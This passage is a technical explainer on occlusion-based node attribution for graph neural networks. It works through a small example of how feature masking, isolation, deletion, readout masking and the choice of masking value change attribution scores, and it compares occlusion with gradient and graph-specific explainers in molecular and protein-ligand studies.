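# Occlusion-based node attribution for graph neural networks, compared with gradient and graph-specific explainers

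## Graph neural networks and what a node attribution claims

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. The nodes might be atoms and the edges the bonds between them, or the nodes bank accounts and the edges payments. Each node has a vector of numbers, its features, which for an atom might record the element and charge. The network updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors, then makes a prediction from the updated vectors. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu et al., 2023) lists healthcare, drug design, recommender systems and fraud detection among the uses of GNNs. In all of these fields, people need reasons to trust a prediction.

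Node occlusion is one of the simplest ways to explain such a prediction. An analyst replaces one node's features, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. The change is harder to interpret than to measure, because a node also passes on information it receives from other nodes.

### Message passing and the readout

The usual notation comes from Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, who showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme. Write $h_v$ for the current vector of node $v$, which starts out as the node's features. In one layer of message passing, each node collects a message from every neighbour, adds the messages up and combines the total with its own vector:

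$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v^{\text{new}} = U(h_v, m_v)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge between $v$ and $w$, and $M$ and $U$ are functions that the network learns in training. All nodes update at the same time, once per layer.

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives a more compact form. It counts each node among its own neighbours, combines the vectors of the whole group with one operation such as a sum or an average, and then applies a weight matrix and a non-linear function. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) fits more than 200 architectures into a single equation that separates where information moves from what information moves. In most networks, the edges determine where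 information moves and the features determine what moves, so changing a node's features does not change the routes. Attention-based networks are an exception because they compute the weight on each edge from the vectors at its ends, so changing a feature also changes the weights.

How the final node vectors are used depends on the task. A node-level prediction, such as whether an account is fraudulent, uses the final vector of that node. A graph-level prediction, such as whether a molecule is toxic, needs a readout, the operation that pools all final node vectors into one vector for the whole graph. The numbering of atoms in a file is arbitrary, so the readout must give the same result for any node order, as sums and averages do. Gilmer and colleagues made graph-level predictions of 13 properties for each of about 134,000 small organic molecules.

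### How far a node's features can travel

In a graph neural network with $L$ layers, a prediction about node $v$ can depend only on nodes within $L$ edges of $v$, which form its receptive field. After one layer, $v$'s vector depends on the features of $v$ and its direct neighbours. The neighbours' vectors now also depend on their own neighbours' features, so a second layer brings in nodes two edges away, and each further layer extends the reach by one edge. Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, proves more generally that if every path of computation from input to output crosses at most $T$ edges, the output at $v$ is independent of the input at any node more than $T$ edges away. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025), in *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, likewise point out that information needs at least $d$ layers to travel $d$ edges.

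Masking the features of a node outside the receptive field does not change a node-level prediction, whatever the features are and however the network was trained. A score of zero at such a node reflects the number of layers and gives no information about the node itself. This rule holds for networks that pass messages only along the graph's edges. A network with attention across the whole graph, or with an added node that connects to all the others, can reach much further. The rule also applies only to masking features, not to deleting nodes. Some networks scale each message by the number of neighbours at both ends of the edge, so deleting a node just outside the receptive field can still shift the prediction by changing a neighbour count. For graph-level predictions, the readout draws on every node, so every node's features can affect the output.

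A node inside the field may have little influence. In a four-layer network, for example, a node four edges away is within reach but may have almost no effect. Xu and colleagues measured the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ by how much a small change in $y$'s features alters $x$'s final vector. For a network that averages over neighbours, and under a simplifying assumption about which units are active, they proved that this influence matches in expectation the probability that a random walk from $x$ ends at $y$. Because random walks often double back, a walk of $T$ steps on an ordinary graph typically ends only about $\sqrt{T}$ edges from its start. Bianchi concludes that methods based on repeated averaging need roughly four times as many updates to double their effective range.

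The number of walks from a node to the target matters as well as the distance, because the node contributes once for each walk. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica give a small example in which a three-layer receptive field of 9 nodes unfolds into a computation tree of 24 nodes.

### Node attribution and node occlusion

A node attribution assigns each node a number for its influence on one particular prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution, the narrower task of dividing a single prediction among its inputs, from interpretability, which they treat as a property of a whole model. On a graph, the natural unit is often the node with all its features. The prediction has to be a single number, so with a multiclass classifier the analyst picks one class and uses its score.

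Node occlusion produces the attribution by masking a node and subtracting the new output from the original one:

$$\text{Occ}(v) = f(X) - f(X_{v \leftarrow b})$$

In this formula, $X$ is the table of all node features, $f$ is the trained network on the given graph, and $X_{v \leftarrow b}$ is the same table with $v$'s row replaced by a masking value $b$, such as zeros. The node and its edges stay in place. The score is positive if masking the node lowers the output and negative if masking raises it. A graph of $n$ nodes takes $n + 1$ runs of the network, and the analyst doesn't need access to its weights. For a node-level prediction, only the nodes in the receptive field need to be masked.

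The score always depends on a comparison, here with $b$. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind and that researchers should report them. Replacing features is one way to remove a node. Another way, described in *GraphSVX* (2021), is to isolate the node from the rest of the graph.

Occlusion began with image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013; conference version 2014), Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". *Towards better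 understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reduced the procedure to a formula that sets one input feature at a time to zero.

Chemists use the same subtraction on molecules. The method in *Similarity maps* starts with a molecule's fingerprint, a coded list of its substructures. It removes every entry that involves a given atom and takes the resulting change in similarity or predicted probability as that atom's weight. For GNNs, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, used occlusion to evaluate other explanations. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020) objected to applying occlusion directly to graphs, arguing that the method does not transfer from images because removing even one node or edge can change a graph drastically. Occlusion has nevertheless stayed in use, and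 *GInX-Eval* (2023) includes it as a heuristic among the explainers it compares.

The alternatives to occlusion fall into two families. Gradient-based methods score a node from the derivative of the output with respect to its features. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes them as carried over directly from images and text. Graph-specific explainers, such as the one in *GNNExplainer* (2019), search for a small part of the graph that accounts for the prediction, often by learning a weight for each edge.

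### A worked example

A path of three nodes, A–B–C, is small enough to check by hand. Each node has a single feature: 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. The network has no weights and no non-linear function. Its single layer adds each node's feature to those of its neighbours, and a readout sums the results.

Node A becomes 2 + 1 = 3, node B becomes 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and node C becomes 1 + 3 = 4. The output is 13. If the letters stand for the features, the whole computation is

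$$(A + B) + (A + B + C) + (B + C) = 2A + 3B + 2C$$

B has the largest coefficient because its feature goes into three node vectors, while A's and C's go into two each. Masking each node in turn with zero gives the following attributions.

| Masked node | Its feature | Node vectors after masking (A, B, C) | Output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3, 6, 4 | 13 | – |
| A | 2 | 1, 4, 4 | 9 | 4 |
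| B | 1 | 2, 5, 3 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 | 6 |

Masking B lowers all three node vectors, but B's own vector is still 5 because B still receives the features of A and C. Masking a node's features therefore doesn't remove the node from the computation. The three attributions add up to 13, the full output, but only because this network is linear and gives zero when all features are zero. In real networks, the attributions are not guaranteed to add up to the output.

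The same path also illustrates the receptive field. Suppose the prediction concerns node A alone. After one layer, A's vector is A + B = 3, so masking C has no effect on it. After a second identical layer, the vector becomes 2A + 2B + C = 9. C now has an attribution of 3 because its value reaches A through B, the only route between them.

### What the numbers can answer

Someone who sees a score of 6 for node C and 3 for node B might think the scores show what the model used, what would change its output, or what matters in the world. These are separate questions, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another.

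What the model used depends only on the model. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) argues that a correct explanation must depend on the model, and that explanations are most useful where a model relies on artefacts that no person would think of. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues take the same position for graphs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026). If a fraud detector relies on a branch code, a correct explanation has to point to the branch code, even if it looks irrelevant to an investigator.

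Even so, "used" has more than one meaning. In the worked example, B's feature has the largest coefficient but the smallest attribution, because its value is only 1. Ranking nodes by how strongly the network weights them would put B first, but occlusion with zero puts it last because it measures the coefficient and the value together.

Occlusion tests only one change per node, setting its features to the masking value. Counterfactual explanations address the wider question of what would change the output. Kakkad and colleagues define them as the smallest change to the input graph that changes the prediction. Suppose the example network labels a graph "active" when its output exceeds 8. Masking C brings the output to 7 and flips the label, while masking A or B does not. But if features can be negative, the smallest single-feature change that flips the label is lowering B by 5/3, which brings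 the output to 8. A or C would have to fall by 2.5. If features cannot be negative, only C can flip the label alone, because A can lower the output by at most 4 and B by at most 3. The answer depends on which changes the analyst allows, and an attribution table does not contain that information.

A model is at best indirect evidence about the infections, molecules or fraud that people want to understand. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports a toy problem that shows the gap between explaining a model's output and explaining the event it predicts. A sick node infects its neighbours along certain edges unless they are immune, and a network learns to predict who is ill after one step. The experimenters asked why node 2 had become infected. A gradient method called sensitivity analysis placed high relevance on node 2 itself, because node 2 would have ended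 up more infected had it been sicker at the start. That is a reasonable account of what would raise the output but a poor account of the infection, which came from node 1. Layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network, gave positive contributions to node 1's sickness and to the edge that transmitted it.

In that experiment, the researchers knew the rule of infection in advance. Usually the rule is unknown, and *BAGEL* (2022) cautions that even when researchers have a reference explanation, the model may not have used it. Masking changes the model's input, not the patient or molecule that the input describes. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal claims only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and data rarely satisfy.

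*QSAR Modeling and Fragment Contribution Analysis of N-Benzyltryptamines*, which did not use GNNs, scored 1,692 atoms for three serotonin receptors by removing each atom and predicting affinity again. Between two of the receptors, the affinities of whole molecules correlated at 0.766, but the contributions of individual atoms correlated at only 0.290. The two receptors may respond to different parts of the molecule, or the atom scores may be much less reliable than the whole-molecule affinities. Both explanations fit these numbers, and to tell them apart a chemist would have to alter the molecules and measure how they bind.

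## What it means to remove a node

The tryptamine study removed whole atoms from the calculation, whereas node occlusion, as defined above, replaces a node's features but keeps the node in the graph. An analyst can also cut the node's edges, or let message passing finish and then suppress the node's final vector. All four operations are called "removing" or "masking" a node. For node B in the worked example, the output falls by 3, 7, 8 or 6, depending on the operation.

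### Four operations

Node occlusion removes a node by replacing its features, an operation called feature masking. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) chose this operation in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* because networks adapt during training to particular structures, such as those of molecules, and perform poorly on fragments of those structures. In the worked example, zeroing B's feature lowered the output from 13 to 10.

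Isolation cuts every edge that touches the node but keeps the node and its features. Isolating B leaves A and C with no neighbours, so all three vectors equal the nodes' own features of 2, 1 and 3, and the output falls by 7 to 6. Message passing treats an undirected edge as two directed ones, and isolation has to cut both. Cutting only the edges out of B lowers the output by 2, and cutting only the edges into B lowers it by 5.

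Deletion removes a node along with its features and edges. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* (2023) uses removal in this sense, and *GNNExplainer* treats a node as a good counterfactual explanation if removing it strongly lowers the predicted probability. Deleting B leaves only A and C, with vectors 2 and 3, so the output falls by 8 to 5. This fall is 1 larger than under isolation because an isolated B still adds its own feature to the readout. If the readout took an average instead of a sum, deletion would also change the number of nodes it divides by. Deletion would then have the smaller effect, lowering the output from 13/3 (about 4.33) to 2.5, while isolation would lower it to 2.

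Readout masking runs every layer on the intact graph and then suppresses the node's final vector. Dropping B's vector of 6 from the sum leaves 7. This applies only to graph-level predictions, because node-level predictions have no readout.

### Which pathways each operation closes

The output of 13 is a sum of seven contributions, one for each feature that enters a node vector. The table lists them and shows which ones each operation on B removes.

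| From | To | Amount | Feature masking | Isolation | Deletion | Readout masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | open | open | open | open |
| B | A | 1 | closed | closed | closed | open |
| A | B | 2 | open | closed | closed | closed |
| B | B | 1 | closed | open | closed | closed |
| C | B | 3 | open | closed | closed | closed |
| B | C | 1 | closed | closed | closed | open |
| C | C | 3 | open | open | open | open |
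| Fall in output | | | 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Feature masking blocks information that starts at B, while readout masking blocks information that ends there. Both block B's contribution to itself. Isolation blocks all messages between B and its neighbours, in both directions.

The choice of operation also changes the order of the nodes.

| Operation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature masking | 4 | 3 | 6 |
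| Isolation | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Deletion | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Readout masking | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Node B ranks last under feature masking and first under the other operations. It has the smallest feature and the most connections, so its rank depends on whether the analyst tests its feature or its position in the graph.

A second layer adds pathways that run through B without starting or ending there. With two identical layers the output is 32, of which 10 comes from features of A and C that pass to B in the first layer and on to A or C in the second. Masking B's features lowers the output by 7 and masking B at the readout lowers it by 13, but neither removes any of those 10 units. Isolation lowers the output by 26 and deletion by 27, because both block the pathways through B in every layer. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) considers a finer operation,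 which removes an edge from a single layer while keeping it in the others.

Isolating a node can also cut off more distant nodes. If A can reach C only through B, isolating B removes A's influence on C too, and B's score includes that loss. *GraphSVX*, which isolates nodes, puts a shortest path back into the graph so it can still measure distant nodes.

### Averages, degree normalisation and bias terms

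The example network adds up its messages, but in a network that averages them, feature masking and isolation can give scores of opposite sign. If a layer averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours, A's vector is the average of 2 and 1, which is 1.5. Zeroing B's feature lowers it to 1, because B still counts as one of the two values in the average. Isolating B raises it to 2, because A now averages over itself alone. If the prediction concerned A, node occlusion would give B a score of +0.5 under feature masking and −0.5 under isolation. Both scores are correct, because feature masking measures the effect of setting B's feature to zero and isolation measures the effect of leaving A with no neighbour.

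The same reversal occurs under degree normalisation. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used architecture, multiplies each message between nodes $u$ and $v$ by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are their numbers of neighbours, counting each node as its own neighbour. On the path, $d_A = 2$ and $d_B = 3$, so A's vector is $2/2 + 1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 1.41. Zeroing B lowers it to 1, but isolating B raises it to 2 because $d_A$ drops to 1.

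Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, worked out when such differences arise. They compared deleting an edge, after which the network recomputes all counts and attention weights, with silencing the edge's message while keeping those quantities as they were. They proved that the two give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node vectors. Adding a message of zero must not change the combined message, which is true of a sum but not of an average. The factor on each message must also not depend on which other edges exist, and this rules out degree normalisation and attention. For the first layer of a network that sums its messages, the difference at node $v$ is

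$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u} \left( c_{uv}^{\text{new}} - c_{uv}^{\text{old}} \right) \psi_{uv}$$

Here $\psi_{uv}$ is the message from $u$ to $v$, $c_{uv}$ is the factor multiplying it before and after the deletion, and the sum runs over the surviving edges. The removed edges do not appear in the formula, so the difference comes entirely from rescaling the remaining messages. For A in the GCN example, the surviving message is A's own feature of 2, and its factor rises from 1/2 to 1, so the difference is 1, which matches the gap between 2 and 1.

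To test whether breaking the conditions matters in practice, Di Mauro and colleagues applied both operations to every possible set of edges in a small irregular graph, using untrained networks. The largest difference in the output score was zero for the two architectures that use plain sums, 0.410 for one that averages, 0.605 for a GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, an attention-based network. Random weights can show that a difference arises but give little evidence of its size after training, and the team also trained networks on nine datasets. The summing networks again gave the same output under both operations, up to rounding error. For GCN and GATv2, the team built one edge ranking with each operation and measured how far the output moved as they removed the top-ranked edges. In 10 of 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, how the two rankings compared depended on which operation the team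 used for this measurement.

Feature masking with zeros resembles silencing a node's messages only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the masked node passes on a new vector computed from its neighbours. In an attention-based network, it also keeps a share of the attention, since the weights on a node's incoming edges must add up to 1. Some developers deliberately keep the unmasked graph's normalisation. The explainer in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) scales messages but computes the neighbour counts on the unmasked graph, so that a mask of all ones reproduces the original prediction exactly.

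Bias terms, the learned constants that many layers add to their results, also remain after feature masking. If each message in the worked example included a constant of 0.5 added to the feature, the output would be 16.5, and zeroing B's feature would lower it to 13.5. The score would still be 3, although B would continue to send 0.5 along three pathways, 1.5 in total. Deletion would remove five pathways along with their constants, so its score would rise from 8 to 10.5.

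### Graphs whose nodes all carry the same features

The hardest case for feature masking is a graph whose nodes all have the same features, so that a prediction can depend only on the graph's structure. This is common in the synthetic graphs that researchers use to test explainers. Di Mauro and colleagues used four such benchmarks. In one of them, BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random graph with either a five-node cycle or a five-node "house" attached, and the network has to predict which. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge.

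If all three features in the worked example are 1, the output is 7, and masking with zero gives A, B and C scores of 2, 3 and 2. These scores carry structural information, because each one counts the node vectors that its node contributes to. But they depend on the masking value. Muschalik and colleagues propose masking with each feature's average over the graph, which here replaces 1 with 1. Every node then scores zero, even though the output depends entirely on how the nodes are connected.

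Zeros avoid that failure but can produce the opposite one. If every node has a feature of 1, a network that averages over each node and its neighbours gives every node a vector of 1 on any graph, so the node vectors contain no information about the edges. With a sum readout, the output for the path is 3 both before and after B is isolated. Yet masking B with zero lowers the output by 1.33, and masking A lowers it by 0.83. B's larger score suggests that its central position matters to the prediction, but the scores only measure the response to a feature value that never occurs in the data. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) replaces masked features with zeros and includes BA-2Motifs among its datasets.

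Even in a summing network, where zeroing features does pick up structure, feature masking measures only part of a node's role. If every node has a feature of 1, the network's output counts walks, which are routes along the edges that take one step per layer and can stay in place for a step. The three-node path with B in the middle has 17 two-step walks. Of these, 7 start at B, another 4 end there, and 4 more only pass through. Zeroing B's feature removes the 7 that start there, and deleting B removes all 15 that involve B.

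The walks that pass through a node matter most when the node is a bridge. *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?* gives an example using ten untrained six-layer networks and a graph with two parts connected by one node. Deleting this bridge node greatly reduced the number of walks from a chosen node and changed that node's vector more than deleting a less critical node did. Di Mauro and colleagues built a benchmark that depends on such connections. Each graph contains two identical houses and is labelled by whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. The average accuracy of their summing networks rose from 0.62 with two layers to 1.00 with five, as messages could travel further along the path between the houses. Feature masking still lets messages pass through every node on that path, so it cannot test what happens when the connection is missing.

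Isolation and deletion do test that, but neither can single out one edge. In BA-2Motifs, removing either endpoint of the extra edge that makes a house also removes at least two other edges, so testing that edge requires removing it alone. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that cutting edges can also produce graphs unlike any in the training data, including chemically implausible molecules. They do not regard either kind of edge removal as generally correct. Deleting an edge suits questions about the connection itself, and silencing it suits questions about the message it carries.

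### The cost in model runs

Isolation, deletion and feature masking each require $N + 1$ runs of the network for a graph of $N$ nodes. Readout masking takes less compute because message passing runs once, and the analyst repeats only the readout and the final prediction step for each node.

Explaining a node-level prediction takes fewer runs when only the nodes in the target's receptive field are occluded. BA-Shape, another synthetic benchmark, has 700 nodes. If a target's receptive field contains 40 of them, 41 runs are enough instead of 701. Under degree normalisation, isolation and deletion also need a run for each node just outside the field.

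Graph-level predictions still need a run for every node, but much of each run repeats earlier work. In a network with $L$ layers, masking one node's features changes only the vectors of nodes within $L$ edges of it, so the analyst can reuse the rest. Muschalik and colleagues used this to score every combination of atoms in a 30-atom molecule with 7,693 runs, where trying each combination directly would take $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Their method requires the readout and the output layer to be linear. Single-node occlusion of the same molecule takes 31 runs.

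### Atom and bond masking in protein–ligand scoring

Drug researchers use scoring functions to predict how strongly a small molecule, the ligand, binds to a protein. Scantlebury, Vost and colleagues (2023), in *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*, asked whether such functions had learned about the contacts between the two molecules or only regularities in the training data. They used two forms of removal. Atom masking deletes one atom from the input and records the change in the score. Bond masking deletes one edge, which in these graphs can join any two nearby atoms, whether or not they are chemically bonded.

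They compared three models on three inhibitors of the protein tankyrase-2, using as a reference PLIP, a program that identifies likely contacts from simple geometric rules. Gnina, a set of image-style networks, has no edges, so they could only mask atoms, and they wrote a new input file for each missing atom. In the first structure, the two ligand atoms that form hydrogen bonds ranked sixth and eighth out of 20. In the third, the three ligand atoms PLIP marked ranked 11th, 13th and 14th out of 30. Bond masking on InteractionGraphNet, a graph-based model, placed two of the three stacking contacts between aromatic rings among the top five edges but found none of the hydrogen bonds. The team's own model, PointVS, learns a weight for each edge, and the edges with the highest weights matched the hydrogen bonds in all three structures.

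A larger comparison gave a similar result. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring protein atoms in each of 20 structures and compared their scores with their distances from the ligand. The average rank correlation was 0.788 for the edge weights of PointVS, 0.093 for atom masking on gnina and −0.071 for bond masking on InteractionGraphNet. They used only 20 of the 285 available structures because masking took much more computation than reading the edge weights.

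These figures do not show that masking explains a model less accurately. Each method was paired with a different model, and the reference was geometry rather than a record of what the models used. InteractionGraphNet may rely little on contacts, since its correlation with measured affinities fell from 0.80 to 0.47 in an earlier test that kept similar binding pockets out of the training data. If so, bond masking may have described it accurately. Still, the choice of method seems to explain part of the gap, because masking atoms or bonds in PointVS also agreed less well with distance than PointVS's edge weights did. For atom masking, this is probably partly because an atom can take part in several contacts at once. Deleting the atom removes them all, so its single score cannot show which contact mattered.

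### Readout masking in molecular models

Deleting an atom can leave a structure that is not a valid molecule. Readout masking avoids this because message passing runs on the complete molecule. Chemists mostly apply readout masking to functional groups and other fragments, in a procedure called substructure mask explanation.

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning*, masked atoms in two networks that predict how well a compound dissolves in water. Where the readout averages the atom vectors, they set the masked vectors to zero and still divided by the original number of atoms. Where it takes the largest value in each position, they left the masked atoms out, since a zero could exceed the real values and become the result. In the GATv2 network, hydroxyl groups scored 0.411 and trifluoromethyl groups −1.023. The signs fit the chemistry,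 since hydroxyl groups tend to make a compound more soluble in water and trifluoromethyl groups less.

However, the scores do not measure the effects of the groups alone. Lin and colleagues used two layers for this task, so each atom's final vector contains information from atoms up to two edges away. Masking a hydroxyl group at the readout therefore also removes some of its neighbours' influence, and leaves in place the information the group has already passed to them.

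*Computing the relative binding affinity of ligands* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which this mixing goes further. The model compares how strongly two similar ligands bind to the same protein. Messages pass between the ligand and the protein, but the model discards the protein atoms before the readout. Readout masking therefore cannot give a protein atom a score, and the protein's influence shows up only in the scores of the ligand atoms that received its messages. For one thrombin inhibitor, the two fragments with the greatest effect on the prediction were the part that differed from the reference ligand and a part that forms two hydrogen bonds with the protein. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the model captures both structural differences and binding contacts. The hydrogen-bonding fragment's score could come from its own atoms or from the messages they received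 from the protein, and readout masking cannot separate the two. Masking the features of the protein atoms before the first layer would test their contribution directly.

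## The choice of masking value

Masking a node's features means replacing them with other values, because a network needs a number in every position of its input. Each substitute measures something different. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) lists the choice of substitute among the settings that can heavily affect an explanation. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) considers zeros, means, random noise, blurring and inpainting, and concludes that theory justifies none of them as "truly non-informative".

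The masking value is hard to choose partly because it must be a valid input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* points out that the same vector can therefore represent either a node with missing features or a real node that happens to have those values.

### A change of sign in the worked example

The output of the three-node example is 2A + 3B + 2C, which comes to 13. Replacing B's feature of 1 with a value $b$ changes the output to $10 + 3b$, so B's attribution is

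$$\text{Occ}(B) = 13 - (10 + 3b) = 3(1 - b)$$

In the same way, A scores $2(2 - b)$ and C scores $2(3 - b)$. The table compares zero with the graph mean, which is 2.

| Masking value | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Graph mean (2) | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

Node B's attribution changes from +3 to −3 when the masking value changes from zero to the mean. Both values are correct, because B raises the output compared with a node whose feature is zero and lowers it compared with an average node. Node A's attribution is zero when the mean is used because its feature equals the mean, even though the network still multiplies that feature by 2.

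The order from highest to lowest is C, A, B in both rows. However, many analysts rank nodes by the absolute value of the score, and in that ranking B moves from last place to first. Under the mean, the scores add up to −1 instead of 13 because their total is the real output minus 14, the output when every feature is 2.

### Fixed values

Zero is the usual masking value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* calls this choice reasonable, "although arbitrary", because an all-zero input often gives an output near zero, even in networks with bias terms. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) reports that integrated gradients, which also needs a starting point for comparison, commonly uses zeros and sometimes ones.

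Masking with a mean compares the node with a typical one. *GRAPHSHAP* (2022) describes the mean or median of a feature over the dataset as the common workaround for classifiers that cannot accept missing features. *GraphSVX* reports that PGM-Explainer, which fits a small probabilistic model to a network's responses to masking, uses the mean over the nodes. A graph mean changes from one graph to the next, so two identical atoms in different molecules are compared with different values. The graph mean also includes the masked node itself. Leaving B out of the average in the example raises the masking value from 2 to 2.5 and lowers B's score from −3 to −4.5.

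An analyst can also mask with a category that never occurs in training, hoping it will represent "unknown". If the input position for that category is zero for every training node, the training data never update the weights attached to it. Those weights keep their random starting values, perhaps shrunk by regularisation, so the attribution depends partly on them. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start could change the scores without changing any prediction on real data.

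A learned vector avoids this if the network trains with it, for example when developers replace random nodes with the same vector throughout training. The vector's meaning then comes partly from the data. If the vector is learned after training, the result depends on the objective the analyst sets. GraphMask, an explainer for edges, replaces each dropped edge with a learned baseline.

### Sampled values and noise

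Instead of one substitute, an analyst can draw many and average the outputs:

$$\text{Occ}_P(v) = f(X) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim P}\left[ f(X_{v \leftarrow b}) \right] \approx f(X) - \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} f(X_{v \leftarrow b_k})$$

Here $b_1, \dots, b_m$ are the $m$ substitutes drawn from the distribution $P$. In a linear network, averaging the scores over these substitutes gives the same score as masking with the mean of $P$. For example, drawing B's substitute from the three features in the graph gives scores of −3, 0 and −6, which average −3.

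In a non-linear network, masking with the mean and averaging over substitute features can give different scores, because the mean can miss a response that some ordinary feature values would trigger. Suppose a final step subtracts 16 from the output and turns any negative result into zero. The original graph then gives 0, and so does masking B with the mean of 2, so B scores 0. But a substitute of 3 raises the output to 19 before the subtraction and the final result to 3, so averaging over the three features gives B a score of −1.

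Samples can be marginal or conditional. Marginal replacement draws the features from the dataset without regard to the rest of the graph. It measures how the prediction would change if the node were some other node from the data. In a molecule, it can put fluorine, which normally forms one bond, in place of a carbon with four bonds.

Conditional replacement draws only features that fit the other nodes, so the score measures what the node adds to the information already in the rest of the graph. This keeps the inputs realistic but can hide what the network uses. Suppose B equals C − A in every graph of the dataset, as it does in the example. Given A and C, the only possible substitute is B's own value of 1, so B scores zero even though the network multiplies it by 3. Marginal replacement would reveal that the network depends on B, but only by creating graphs in which B does not equal C − A.

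Conditional sampling also needs a model of which features tend to occur together, and errors in that model affect the scores. *GraphSVX* defines its scores using the expected prediction given the known features, but in practice it replaces the unknown features with their dataset mean. For images, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* describes sampling replacement values based on the surrounding pixels as extremely slow and only marginally better than using a fixed value.

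Unlike both kinds of sampling, random noise can produce values that do not occur in the data. In the linear example, noise with a mean of zero gives B an average score of 3, the same as masking with zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the scores from single draws have a standard deviation of $3\sigma$. In a non-linear network, the average score can also depend on $\sigma$, so the analyst has to justify both the mean and the standard deviation of the noise.

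### What the values mean for different features

Molecular networks often encode an atom's element as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position for that element and zeros elsewhere. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (Musiał, Zieliński and Danel, 2025) uses ten elements and an eleventh position for "Other". No real atom has an all-zero vector under this encoding, because it would mean an atom of no element. "Other" is a more natural substitute, but if the training data contain rare elements, it means "a rare element" rather than "unknown". If they contain none, the weights for that position are untrained, as described above.

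Averaging one-hot atom vectors produces a blend of elements. Without its hydrogens, ethanol has two carbons and one oxygen, so its mean is two thirds carbon and one third oxygen. A dataset mean also treats elements unequally. If three quarters of the atoms in a dataset are carbon, the mean is mostly carbon, so replacing a carbon with it changes the input much less than replacing a nitrogen does. Carbons may then score low because they are common. Sampling whole vectors from other atoms avoids blends, since every substitute is a real element.

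Standardising a feature subtracts its training mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a standardised value of zero represents the training mean. Masking with zeros can therefore give opposite results on raw and standardised features. Suppose the example network took standardised inputs, with a training mean of 2 and weights adjusted to give the same outputs. Setting B to zero would then give −3, instead of the +3 it gives on the raw features. Readers need to know the preprocessing to tell which comparison "masked with zeros" describes.

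Masking a count with zero can be realistic, since many atoms have no attached hydrogens, but it can also contradict the graph, as when a bank account with payment edges is given zero payments. Masking with the mean may give the account 2.4 payments, which is impossible for a count but may be close enough to real values to do little harm.

Coordinates are even harder to mask because the origin is usually arbitrary. A network that uses only the distances between atoms gives the same prediction wherever the molecule is placed, but replacing an atom's coordinates with zeros moves it to the origin, so the atom's score depends on the molecule's original placement. Using the mean position of the molecule's atoms removes this dependence but can put the masked atom on top of another one. It often makes more sense to mask the atom's element and leave its coordinates unchanged.

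### The off-distribution objection

A common objection to occlusion is that masked graphs are off-distribution inputs, unlike anything the model saw in training. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Training shapes a network's outputs on graphs like those in the training data.
2. A masked graph is unlike them.
3. The network's output on such a graph is therefore unreliable.
4. An attribution that subtracts this output is unreliable too.

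The premise about training is hard to dispute, although networks generalise to some extent. Whether a masked graph resembles the training data depends on the masking value, and the resemblance can be measured. Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, compared the internal vectors that a solubility model computed for masked and unmasked molecules. Molecules with zeroed atoms lay further from the test set than molecules in which a generator had replaced the same atoms with plausible fragments. If developers recorded missing entries in the real data as zeros, zeros may be ordinary inputs.

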